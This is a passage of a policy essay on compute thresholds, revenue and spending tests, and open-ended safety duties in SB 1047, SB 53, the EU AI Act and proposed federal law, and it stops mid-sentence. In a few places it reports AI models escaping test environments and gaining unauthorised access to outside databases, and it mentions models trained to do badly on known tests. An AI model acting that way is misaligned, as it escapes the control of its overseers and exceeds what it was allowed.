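Counts from 2026 suggest that models have crossed 10^26 at about the projected pace or a little more slowly. Crowell & Moring put the number at a handful by the middle of the year, while Epoch AI had projected about ten. The comparison is loose because many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it and can easily miss models. For 10^25, the last firm count is the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified by June 2025, which accumulated over a little more than two years, or about 15 a year. Reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year, which is only modestly faster, and by April 2026 tens of models were reportedly about to cross.

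These numbers support part of what Sacks says. A fixed threshold of 10^25 will probably cover well over a hundred models within a few years, most of them far from the frontier. But a threshold of 10^26 has the same problem a little later. Kumar and Manning expect the lower threshold to cover only about twice as many models as the higher one by the end of 2028, although the two differ by a factor of ten.

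At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, choosing 10^26 over 10^25 delays the problem by about 18 months. If the largest run is at 10^27 in late 2026, as Sacks says, a threshold of 10^26 would be a hundredth of the largest run by about the middle of 2028. His objection to 10^25 would then apply equally to 10^26. If Congress passed a bill in 2027 and its duties began a year later, the 10^26 threshold might be in force for only a few months before that happened.

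Counts of models also overstate the number of companies involved. The 33 models above 10^25 in June 2025 came from 12 developers, and a large developer can release several covered models in a year using much the same staff and procedures. Some of the 12 are outside the United States, and together they are far fewer than most of Silicon Valley's companies. The number has surely risen since, but the framework's size conditions would exclude some of the newcomers.

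### Models that stay below 10^26

The stronger argument for 10^25 is that a threshold of 10^26 would miss many models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. By contrast, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, Transformer's defence of such thresholds from late 2024, argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so dangerous abilities would probably appear in those models first.

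McCandlish's statement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so "most" could be true of the small ones even if the strongest are above 10^26. The statement also covers only released models, whereas the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July were internal. A company that leaves out synthetic data or part of its reinforcement learning can report a lower total than the European Commission's method would give. McCandlish also works for the company that proposed the lower threshold. Exact totals for each model, with the counting method, would resolve most of these doubts.

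Even so, the statement suggests that a law can cover a company without covering all of its models. A single model above 10^26 makes Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, subject to the law's general duties. But duties that attach to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release, would not apply to models below the threshold. The public could therefore get a report on the largest model but have no right to one on a slightly smaller model that many more people use.

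The statement also complicates Sacks's comparison. If the best models take 10^27 operations but most of a leading company's releases take less than 10^26, the largest run is a poor guide to what leading companies sell. A threshold of 10^25 is a hundredth of the largest run, but it may be a fifth or a tenth of an ordinary release.

#### Better algorithms

If efficiency doubles every nine months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, methods improved about 17-fold between Biden's order in October 2023 and December 2026. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train with 2023 methods would now take about 6 × 10^24, or about 1.4 × 10^24 if progress has sped up to a doubling every six months.

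On either assumption, a law meant to keep the level of capability that Biden's drafters chose would now need a threshold below 10^25, so Anthropic's number is high by that measure. But developers already have plenty of experience with models at least that capable. If those models have proved manageable, the old level was too cautious and there is no reason to keep it. The calculation shows how much more capable a model trained with 10^26 operations is now than it was under Biden, but it doesn't show which level of capability is dangerous.

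Efficiency estimates also average over many changes in method and over general measures of performance. A new training technique might improve programming much more than chemistry, so a developer could reach a dangerous level in one field well before the average suggests.

#### Computation spent on answers

The Center for Data Innovation, which objects to both numbers, adds that training compute is a poor measure for reasoning models because much of their computation goes into answering queries. These models generate lengthy reasoning before they reply, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer.

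A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about 2 × 10^16 if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one cannot. Neither adds to training compute, so the same model could be harmless when it uses little compute per answer and dangerous when it uses a lot, and be equally far from the threshold in both cases.

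Transformer suggested counting this computation as well. It is hard to see how a coverage test could do so, since the amount depends on what users ask and how much they will pay. Five hundred million of the longer answers would add up to 10^25 operations, but those would mostly be separate tasks, and completing them would not make the model more capable. A regulator could more sensibly ask developers to test a model with a generous amount of computation for each problem, although that helps only once the law covers the model.

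Transformer's other suggestion, counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, is more practical, and SB 53 already does it. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so the total then includes some of the compute that makes these models more capable.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

If the number goes out of date as training runs grow, Congress could define it as a share of the largest run. Kumar and Manning examined a version that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. If the largest run is 10^27, the threshold is 10^26, and it rises to 4 × 10^26 when somebody trains a model with 4 × 10^27.

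This keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the fixed thresholds covered more each year than the year before. It would almost completely answer Sacks's complaint about scope without an amendment to the law.

To know before training whether the law would cover its model, a developer would need to know how large its rivals' runs were. Suppose a company plans a run of 10^26. The law covers the new model if the largest run so far was 6 × 10^26, which puts the threshold at 6 × 10^25, but not if it was 2 × 10^27, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^26. The leading companies treat these figures as trade secrets, so the company may have no way to tell which threshold applies.

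Once training has started, the uncertainty at least runs in only one direction. The size of the largest run to date can only increase, so a company that begins below the threshold stays below it unless it adds more training itself. A company that begins above the threshold may lose its duties halfway through because a rival has trained a huge new model, but that is much less awkward than acquiring duties halfway through.

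An agency could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing a threshold each January for the whole year. Developers could then plan around a fixed number, but the agency would need reliable reports of the largest runs. Publishing a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would also reveal that run's size to every competitor, although rounding would hide some of the detail.

The more serious drawback, which the EU's moving definition shares, is that a relative threshold stops covering models that remain dangerous. With training runs growing 4.6-fold a year and efficiency improving about 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise nearly 12-fold a year in computation adjusted for efficiency. A model could escape coverage in 2028 despite being as capable as one the law treated as a possible cause of catastrophe in 2027. That may be acceptable if the law's only purpose is to watch for new dangers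 at the frontier.

A leading developer could also exempt its own products by training one enormous model for internal use. After a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations, its 4 × 10^26 model would fall below the threshold, even if millions of people used it.

### A definition that a federal agency keeps current

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies and keep a capability-based definition up to date. Such a definition targets danger more directly than a compute threshold of either 10^25 or 10^26, and it could cover a distilled or unusually efficient model that falls below both.

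The think tank also wants the category to stay relatively small, which may conflict with the first aim. If 200 models gain the ability to find and exploit serious software flaws, a definition based on that ability will cover all 200. Keeping the category small would then mean raising the required level of ability for reasons unrelated to how much damage the models can do. Congress would have to tell the agency which aim comes first.

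As with SB 1047's performance clause, a developer often could not be sure before training whether it would be covered, and here the agency might also change the definition during the run. Companies planning models near the cutoff would have to prepare for duties that might never apply, or risk learning after training that they should have had stronger security from the start.

Direct testing also requires deciding which models to test. Transformer argued that without a compute filter, every new model would need expensive evaluations, which large companies could afford and start-ups could not. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 new models and tests that cost $200,000 each, testing every model would cost $200 million, while testing only the 30 above a compute threshold would cost $6 million. Cheaper automated tests would narrow the gap, but they may miss dangerous abilities.

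The agency could combine the two approaches by using capability tests to choose a number of operations. Suppose it tests 40 models and finds that, among those that give substantial help with a cyberattack, the smallest training run took 4 × 10^25 operations. If a year of algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed by a factor of 2.5, the agency could set the next year's threshold at 1.6 × 10^25. Developers would then only need to count operations, and could tell from the plan for a training run whether it would cross the threshold. SB 1047 would have required its agency to do something similar, and the FRONTIER Act's power to adjust the threshold by rule might allow it.

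For this to work, the 40 models would have to include some below the current threshold. An agency that tested only covered models could learn that some were harmless and raise the threshold, but it would never find the small, dangerous models that would justify lowering it. The new threshold would still miss models that get their ability from distillation or specialised data, so the agency would also need a way to cover individual models, as the European Commission can.

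Testing models for dangerous capabilities fits the stated purpose of these laws better than a relative threshold does, because the laws are meant to prevent severe harm and a relative threshold measures only how a model ranks against others. But testing is much more work for the agency. The agency needs only one figure a year to set a relative threshold, while testing requires skilled testers, access to unreleased models and a defensible view of how much help with a weapon is too much.

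### Whether developers have trained just below the line

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer limited a training run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the way some French firms kept their staff below 50. McCandlish's statement does not show it either, because a developer may use less than 10^26 operations for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the lower cost of training and running a smaller model.

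The lack of evidence that models cluster just below the threshold is only weakly reassuring, because such a cluster would be almost impossible to detect. French economists could see the bulge of firms with 49 employees because they had records of each firm's headcount. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less precise.

Transformer argued that a company was very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about how it was trained. That is persuasive for the largest runs, but a company can avoid a threshold without lying, by training a little less or by counting compute in a favourable way. Far more companies could do this at 10^25, where a run may cost only a few million dollars. A regulator could check for avoidance by collecting compute figures from well below the threshold, say from 5 × 10^25 for a limit of 10^26, and looking for an unusual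 number of runs just under the limit.

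## Open-ended duties for the developers the number covers

A developer can tell whether the law covers it by counting its training operations. It usually knows much less about what the law requires, because the main safety duties in SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and SB 53 are all standards.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* took its standard from negligence law. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. Suppose a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and its filters stop 98 out of 100 requests for that help. The bill didn't specify how many the filters had to stop, so the developer would have had to decide whether the remaining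 risk was unreasonable, and a court might have decided differently after an attack.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but it doesn't specify how far they must reduce it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. But under the code, each company writes its own safety framework and justifies the level of risk it accepts, so the company is still the first to judge how much risk is acceptable.

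California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses national and international technical standards, how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response. The developer decides what to say on each of these topics. Once the framework is public, its more specific promises work like rules. For example, if a developer promises to test every model for hacking ability before release, an official can later check whether it did.

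The same laws also contain true rules, mostly about paperwork and timing. SB 1047 would have made developers keep their test results for as long as a model was available plus five years, according to Inside Global Tech. SB 53 requires developers to review their framework at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

| Law | Main safety duty | Who interprets it first | Who can disagree | A rule among the duties |
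|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | The developer | A court | Keep test results for the model's life plus five years |
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The provider | The Commission, then the courts | Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold |
| SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | The Attorney General, mainly over whether the developer followed it | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |

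A precise deadline can still depend on a standard. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and identifying one kind of incident requires judging whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. SB 1047's definition, in the text reproduced by AGORA, covered events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. This definition would have covered more near misses than SB 53's does, but developers would have found it harder to tell which events they had to report.

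### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of a new technology start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and make them more specific as knowledge grows. This is known as principles-based regulation. The principles are standards, but the first to interpret them is a company deciding how to comply, rather than a judge. British financial firms, for example, must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, and they work out for themselves what that involves.

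The proposal depends on close supervision. Regulators would need powers to demand information and correct poor practices, and might station staff permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Independent experts would test models and audit companies. Regulators would urgently need to hire people who could judge the safety cases, test results and audits.

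To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests match the public's. They then ask whether legislators, regulators or technical standards bodies should write the details. That depends on each group's expertise and interests, how often the details will need updating, and whether anyone can supervise the group that writes them.

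They apply these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper. One is "responsible capability scaling", the practice closest to SB 53's framework. Under it, a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them, sets out the safeguards each would require, and promises to pause if it cannot provide them.

- **The risk.** People understood the dangers poorly in 2024, and the dangers were changing fast, which favours a general requirement.
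- **What would reduce it.** There was no settled way to test for dangerous capabilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which capability. This also favours a general requirement.
- **Who should write the details.** Companies had most of the expertise and the confidential information, and the details might need updating faster than legislators, regulators or technical bodies could manage. None of the three was ready to write them.

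The law should therefore require a policy and describe its main parts, but leave the capability thresholds and tests to the company, with a regulator supervising. California enacted a very similar law, SB 53, a year later, though with much less supervision. It does not require developers to get their frameworks approved, and California had no independent audit requirement in law when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed SB 813, the 2026 bill on independent assessment.

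Schuett and colleagues reach a different answer when they apply the same questions to reporting. They think reporting requirements can be quite specific from the start, because governments know roughly what information they need, regulators collect information routinely, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The laws above fit this view, since their rules are mostly about records, notices and deadlines.

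### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice, and accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of them are wrong.

| Assumption in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly holds, although cyber risks are better documented |
| Many safety practices are immature | Holds |
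| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Probably holds |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Holds for expertise; their access to information has improved |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Developers can handle uncertain requirements | Holds for the largest companies, but is doubtful for smaller ones |

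The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reports that dangers once thought hypothetical are now documented, such as models finding unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. It still calls AI's future profoundly uncertain, and it credits companies with much of the relevant expertise. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about its support for flexible duties. But the Governor of California, from a less friendly position, gives similar evidence that practices are immature, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

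Open-ended duties protect the public only if somebody notices when a company has interpreted them badly. This is the most important assumption behind them, and it is untested. The European Commission can now demand documents and test models, but its evaluation unit is small. No regulator appears to have publicly rejected a frontier developer's safety framework as inadequate. Judging a safety case may be easier than writing a rulebook, but a regulator with too few specialists could do both badly.

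The last assumption is weaker now that the laws cover more companies. In 2024 a handful of developers were at the frontier, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they could easily afford to argue with a regulator about what "acceptable" means. At least a dozen developers have now passed the EU's threshold.

### Companies that write their own requirements

Critics object that open-ended duties let companies set their own requirements. SB 53 is especially vulnerable to this objection because the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, chooses the safeguards, and then has to follow only its own commitments.

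The law may even reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for hacking ability every three months and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both go five months without a test, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it has not. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably advise the vaguer wording, although publication gives companies some reason to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks.

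Outside assessments support the objection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The rest were far behind even on basic transparency. The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for stricter rules, but the finding is consistent with the assumption that companies' incentives differ from the public's. The institute finished collecting evidence in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The report is a reasonable guide to what companies do voluntarily, but it cannot show whether a legal duty to publish and follow a framework has improved their behaviour.

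Supporters of principles reply that detailed rules written early would lock immature practices into law. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. In 2023 this would have been sensible, because developers relied on the method to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024, research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A developer bound by the rule would have had to keep using the older method and would have had less reason to look for a better one.

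Companies can also game detailed rules. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on whichever safety test the law named.

American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules. These did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators found them too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Its officials had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the industry, so their early rules would probably be worse.

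This reply is a good argument against rules that prescribe methods, but a weak defence of letting companies judge their own results. Even when nobody knows the best way to test for a dangerous capability, a law can require someone outside the company to examine the tests and the data behind them. Outside assessors of AI companies still rarely get the access to confidential information that auditors in other industries routinely get. More outside checking would answer much of the objection without writing any particular safety method into law.

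### California's proposed baseline

In November 2026, Newsom's office proposed that the state, not companies, set baseline safety requirements, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) says the executive order behind the proposal revives parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

He has moved far on shutdown requirements. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A 2025 draft of SB 53 asked them only to disclose whether they could, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The new proposal would require verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

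Schuett and colleagues predicted a move from principles to specific rules, but they treated who writes a requirement and how specific it is as separate questions. The proposal clearly changes who writes it. How specific the baseline will be is still open, as three invented versions show:

| Possible baseline | Result required | Method required |
|---|---|---|
| Keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | Open | Open |
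| Block at least 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests in an approved test | Fixed | Open |
| Use a named filter and a named training method | Open | Fixed |

The first version, though written by the state, would be as open-ended as the principle Schuett and colleagues suggested. The second seems closest to the model supporters have in mind. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* a system in which government sets outcome-based requirements and licensed private organisations check whether companies meet them. Such a requirement can be as exact as a speed limit and still leave developers free to improve their methods. But it needs a good test, and an outdated test can mislead as much as an outdated compute threshold.

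Much of the proposal belongs to the first stage of Schuett and colleagues' plan rather than the later move to rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, says in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the state's report calls for mandatory evaluators embedded in companies. This resembles the suggestion of placing regulators in developers' offices. California is mostly adding the supervision that SB 53 lacked, along with a power to write more specific requirements later. It is also responding to a series of incidents, whereas Schuett and colleagues expected rules to follow once good practices had emerged and regulators could judge them.

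Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who otherwise praised the report, noted that its proposal leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. If developers do both, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one, and the original objection could apply again.

### A sharp line and an uncertain cost

A company just above a compute threshold has these open-ended duties and may be unable to tell what they will cost, while a company just below it has none of them. The less predictable the cost is, the more it matters where the threshold is set.

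Suppose a start-up with $30 million in the bank can train a model just below a threshold of 10^25 operations or one just above it, and the larger model would earn an extra $6 million. If the law requires a fixed list of tests costing $2 million for models above the threshold, the start-up will train the larger model. Now suppose the law instead requires "acceptable" risk, with a 1 in 20 chance that a regulator will demand changes costing $40 million and no compliance costs otherwise. The average cost is still $2 million, but the start-up now faces a 1 in 20 chance of bankruptcy, so it may well stay below the threshold. A company with $10 billion would train the larger model in both cases.

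Moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 can therefore expose smaller companies to a risk that only large ones can absorb, which may be part of why people argue so fiercely about a factor of ten. An expensive duty can make a threshold important even when the cost is certain, as the French labour laws did, and uncertainty about the cost makes it more important.

A threshold's importance depends on how much the duties differ on each side of it. American negligence law already requires everyone, including developers of small models, to take reasonable care, and those who do not may have to pay for foreseeable harm. SB 1047's standard of care therefore added less to existing duties than it appeared to. The larger changes at its threshold were the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the required safety protocol, and the state's power to enforce them.

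Whether a company can predict the cost of complying with vague wording depends on who decides what the words mean. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, so it can largely choose its costs in advance, but this also lets it set its own requirements. Legislators also limited the cost of a mistake by reducing the maximum penalty from the $10 million in an earlier version, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided what "reasonable" meant after a disaster, when hindsight bias is strongest.

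California's proposal could both lower and raise the cost of being covered. A published baseline with exact results would let a developer budget for compliance before training. The emergency shutdown power would add a small chance of a very large loss. A company whose model earned $10 million a day would lose $100 million if it were offline for ten days. Even if the state rarely used this power, companies near the threshold would have to take it into account.

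The proposal would also change part of the threshold. AVERI, a non-profit group that promotes independent AI audits, says the report would treat a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would cover rich laboratories that have no product yet. They can usually afford an uncertain duty, but the legislature would have to decide how much investment counts, and a company just above that figure would face the same uncertain cost.

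## Why drafters chose numbers to decide who is covered

Under Kaplow's model, a standard seems better than a rule for frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, so a rule written for them would rarely be applied. The companies' AI models also vary widely, and training methods change so fast that a fixed threshold is soon outdated. Drafters mostly used standards for the main safety duties, but they used numbers to decide who is covered.

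### How often the question comes up

Drafters may have chosen numbers because far more people need to know whether a law applies than what it requires. Only a handful of companies ever have to decide whether their safeguards are adequate, but anyone who trains a fairly large model has to ask whether the law applies. An investor in the company or a business that plans to build on the model may need to know too. So may employees, because SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers at frontier developers, and an engineer who wants to report a danger has to find out whether the employer is one.

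The question of who is covered is also much the same from one developer to the next. Developers of two very different models can both count the operations used in training, but a safeguard that works for one model may be useless for the other.

Many developers would find a standard easy to apply. The developer of a small customer-service chatbot would know at once that it met no sensible definition of a dangerous model. A number mainly helps developers whose models are large enough to raise doubts about whether the law covers them. There are many such models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of writing.

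Suppose that under a capability-based definition, 200 developers each had to spend $50,000 on tests and legal advice to learn whether the law covered them, for a total of $10 million. Counting operations might cost them $500 each, or $100,000 in total. If the law covered only ten of them, most of the saving would go to the 190 developers it was never meant to cover. Exact rules about safeguards would save interpretation costs only for the ten it covered, and legislators would have to rewrite those rules whenever methods changed.

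A Texas bill shows how hard it can be for people to find out whether a law covers them when many of them have to apply a standard. HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that "decision" could include small steps towards a final choice. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. They oppose this kind of law and chose an extreme example, but even in ordinary cases a great many businesses would have had to work out what "material" meant.

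No drafter appears to have justified a compute threshold by the number of people who would have to apply it, so this explanation is an inference. It accounts fairly well for the use of a rule but not for the choice of compute, since a threshold of 1,000 employees would be just as easy to apply.

### The reasons on record

The best-documented reason for preferring compute to a capability test is that developers know early how much compute a model will use. According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, companies allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. California's legislators made this early knowledge one of the criteria for revising SB 53's definitions.

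*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's experts published in June 2025, explains that a law can hardly expect a developer to handle its training data in a particular way if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. This is a good reason to base coverage on an input to the model, but planned spending would also qualify as an input.

California's legislators also wanted to reassure small developers. Senator Wiener stressed that SB 53 applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and said that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed his statement in its July 2025 analysis of the bill.

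That version of the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer, but not extend it to poorer companies or companies well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that such companies might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the only option was to report this to the legislature with a proposal. Legislators were willing to leave a known risk outside the law, at least for a time, to keep their promise to small companies.

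A compute threshold alone was not reassuring enough, so Wiener agreed in July to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, which legislators later raised. The committee said the addition responded to the California report's criticism of using compute alone. But the report had also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size. Leading AI developers can have few employees, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

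Requiring both conditions solves half of this problem. A supermarket chain that is trying out AI will not train a model with 10^26 operations, so it isn't covered, whatever its revenue. But a small company with a dangerous model still escapes the heaviest duties. The report did accept size thresholds meant to protect start-ups, which gave the committee some support.

There is also plenty of evidence that drafters copied numbers, although this does not explain why the first drafters wanted one. The July analysis notes that 10^26 "matches one of the thresholds used in SB 1047" and is ten times the EU's figure, but gives no measurement showing that danger begins there. It also mistakes the total number of operations for a rate per second, which suggests that the committee took the figure from earlier laws without examining it closely. The $100 million revenue figure matched one that Anthropic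 had published nine days before the hearing. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, an Arizona bill, HB 4098, repeated the combination of compute, cost and distillation in New York's original act.

There is weaker evidence that drafters chose numbers because outsiders can verify them, or because regulators lack the capacity to test models. Legislators did want verification, since they listed it among SB 53's criteria. As a reason for it, the California report points to earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and "null compliance", meaning no visible sign that they had complied, was widespread.

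But the report doesn't rate compute especially highly here, since checking a total may require monitoring the developer's chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* is more optimistic, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour and their records could confirm a total. Those records would help less when a developer owns its data centres. The need for verification therefore supports using a number that someone can check, but it isn't a strong reason to choose compute.

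The argument that drafters chose numbers because regulators lack the capacity to evaluate models comes mostly from scholars. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a lack of technical expertise in government. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that evaluators have no standard way to test a model's capabilities and that a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. It also notes that proving a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving it has one. The nearest official statement is the European Commission's explanation, quoted in *Beyond FLOPs*, that the capabilities of models above its threshold are "not yet well enough understood". This shows that officials were unsure about the models, but not that they chose a number because they had too few testers.

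Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if a dangerous ability brought a model under the law, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Drafters do not seem to have used this argument. A company that tested whether its model could help make a nerve agent might bring itself under the law, but it could skip the test and say it knew of no danger. A compute threshold removes this incentive because running the test does not change the number of operations. Legislators could instead require every developer to test, but then even small companies would have to pay for it.

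### Vagueness and delegation in American law

American constitutional law gives drafters further reasons to be precise. Under the vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required certain contractors to pay the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality." A contractor could not tell which of several wages was the current one, or where the locality ended.

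A law that covered "frontier models" without defining them might face a similar challenge. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls the scope of such a law unacceptably uncertain, mainly for the practical reason that some companies would do more than the law required and others would break it by mistake.

Concern about vagueness, however, probably does little to explain why drafters chose a number. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulation and civil penalties than in criminal law, and American law has long required people to take "reasonable care". Drafters worried about vagueness would also have had at least as much reason to make the duties precise, since companies pay penalties for breaking them, yet they left the main duties open.

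The other doctrines concern how much Congress can leave to federal agencies. Under *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Courts now interpret the statute themselves and follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

A federal statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading as reasonable. Today the court would probably choose between the two readings itself. An agency that turned "frontier model" into a number without express permission would face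 the same risk.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The older nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to satisfy, and the Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935. The doctrine may become stricter, however.

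These doctrines favour some ways of writing a federal coverage test over others.

| Wording of the statute | What the agency could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 10^26 operations" | Apply the number | Only Congress can change it |
| "More than 10^26 operations, or another number the agency sets" | Raise or lower the number | The agency cannot replace compute with another measure |
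| "Models that meet technical conditions set by the agency" | Choose the measure and the number | A court may reject a large expansion as a major question |
| "Models as capable as the best of 2024", with no mention of an agency | Publish its own interpretation | A court may prefer a different one |

The third wording resembles Biden's order. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* imagines a federal licensing law written this way, under which an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Developers then find a way to build highly capable models with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover them. A court sceptical of regulation might decide that Congress never clearly authorised such a change, even though Congress had told the agency to keep the definition up to date.

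This makes it difficult to follow the California report's advice that policymakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Congress could reduce the risk by naming alternatives in the statute, such as operations, spending and tested capabilities. Regulators have needed a new measure before. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform per second. The Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

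Even an agency with clear authority to update a threshold may not be able to do it quickly. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several more months. Training runs grow so fast that a new threshold could be badly out of date by the time it took effect. Congress can, however, set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

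None of this explains why drafters first chose numbers. Biden's order and the first version of SB 1047 both used 10^26 before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, and American doctrine does not apply to the EU. The federal limits on delegation don't bind state legislatures, which follow their own constitutions.

California's legislators seem to have had political reasons for keeping control of the number. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the removal of the Attorney General's power to opponents' concerns. Legislators kept the decision about whom the law covers, but they let another state office designate federal rules that could stand in for parts of SB 53.

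The doctrines matter more in Congress. The original FRONTIER Act uses wording close to the second example in the table, which is probably the safest way to give an agency some control, but the agency may be unable to respond if compute stops being a useful measure.

### Counting money instead of operations

Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose the strongest alternative, which is to cover companies based on their spending on AI research and development. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

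One argument against using compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Developers had improved earlier models mainly by training them with more compute, but much of o1's ability came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

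Reinforcement learning has also made training compute harder to define. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, about 99 per cent of training compute went into pre-training. By mid-2025, observers thought that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several awkward questions about what to count:

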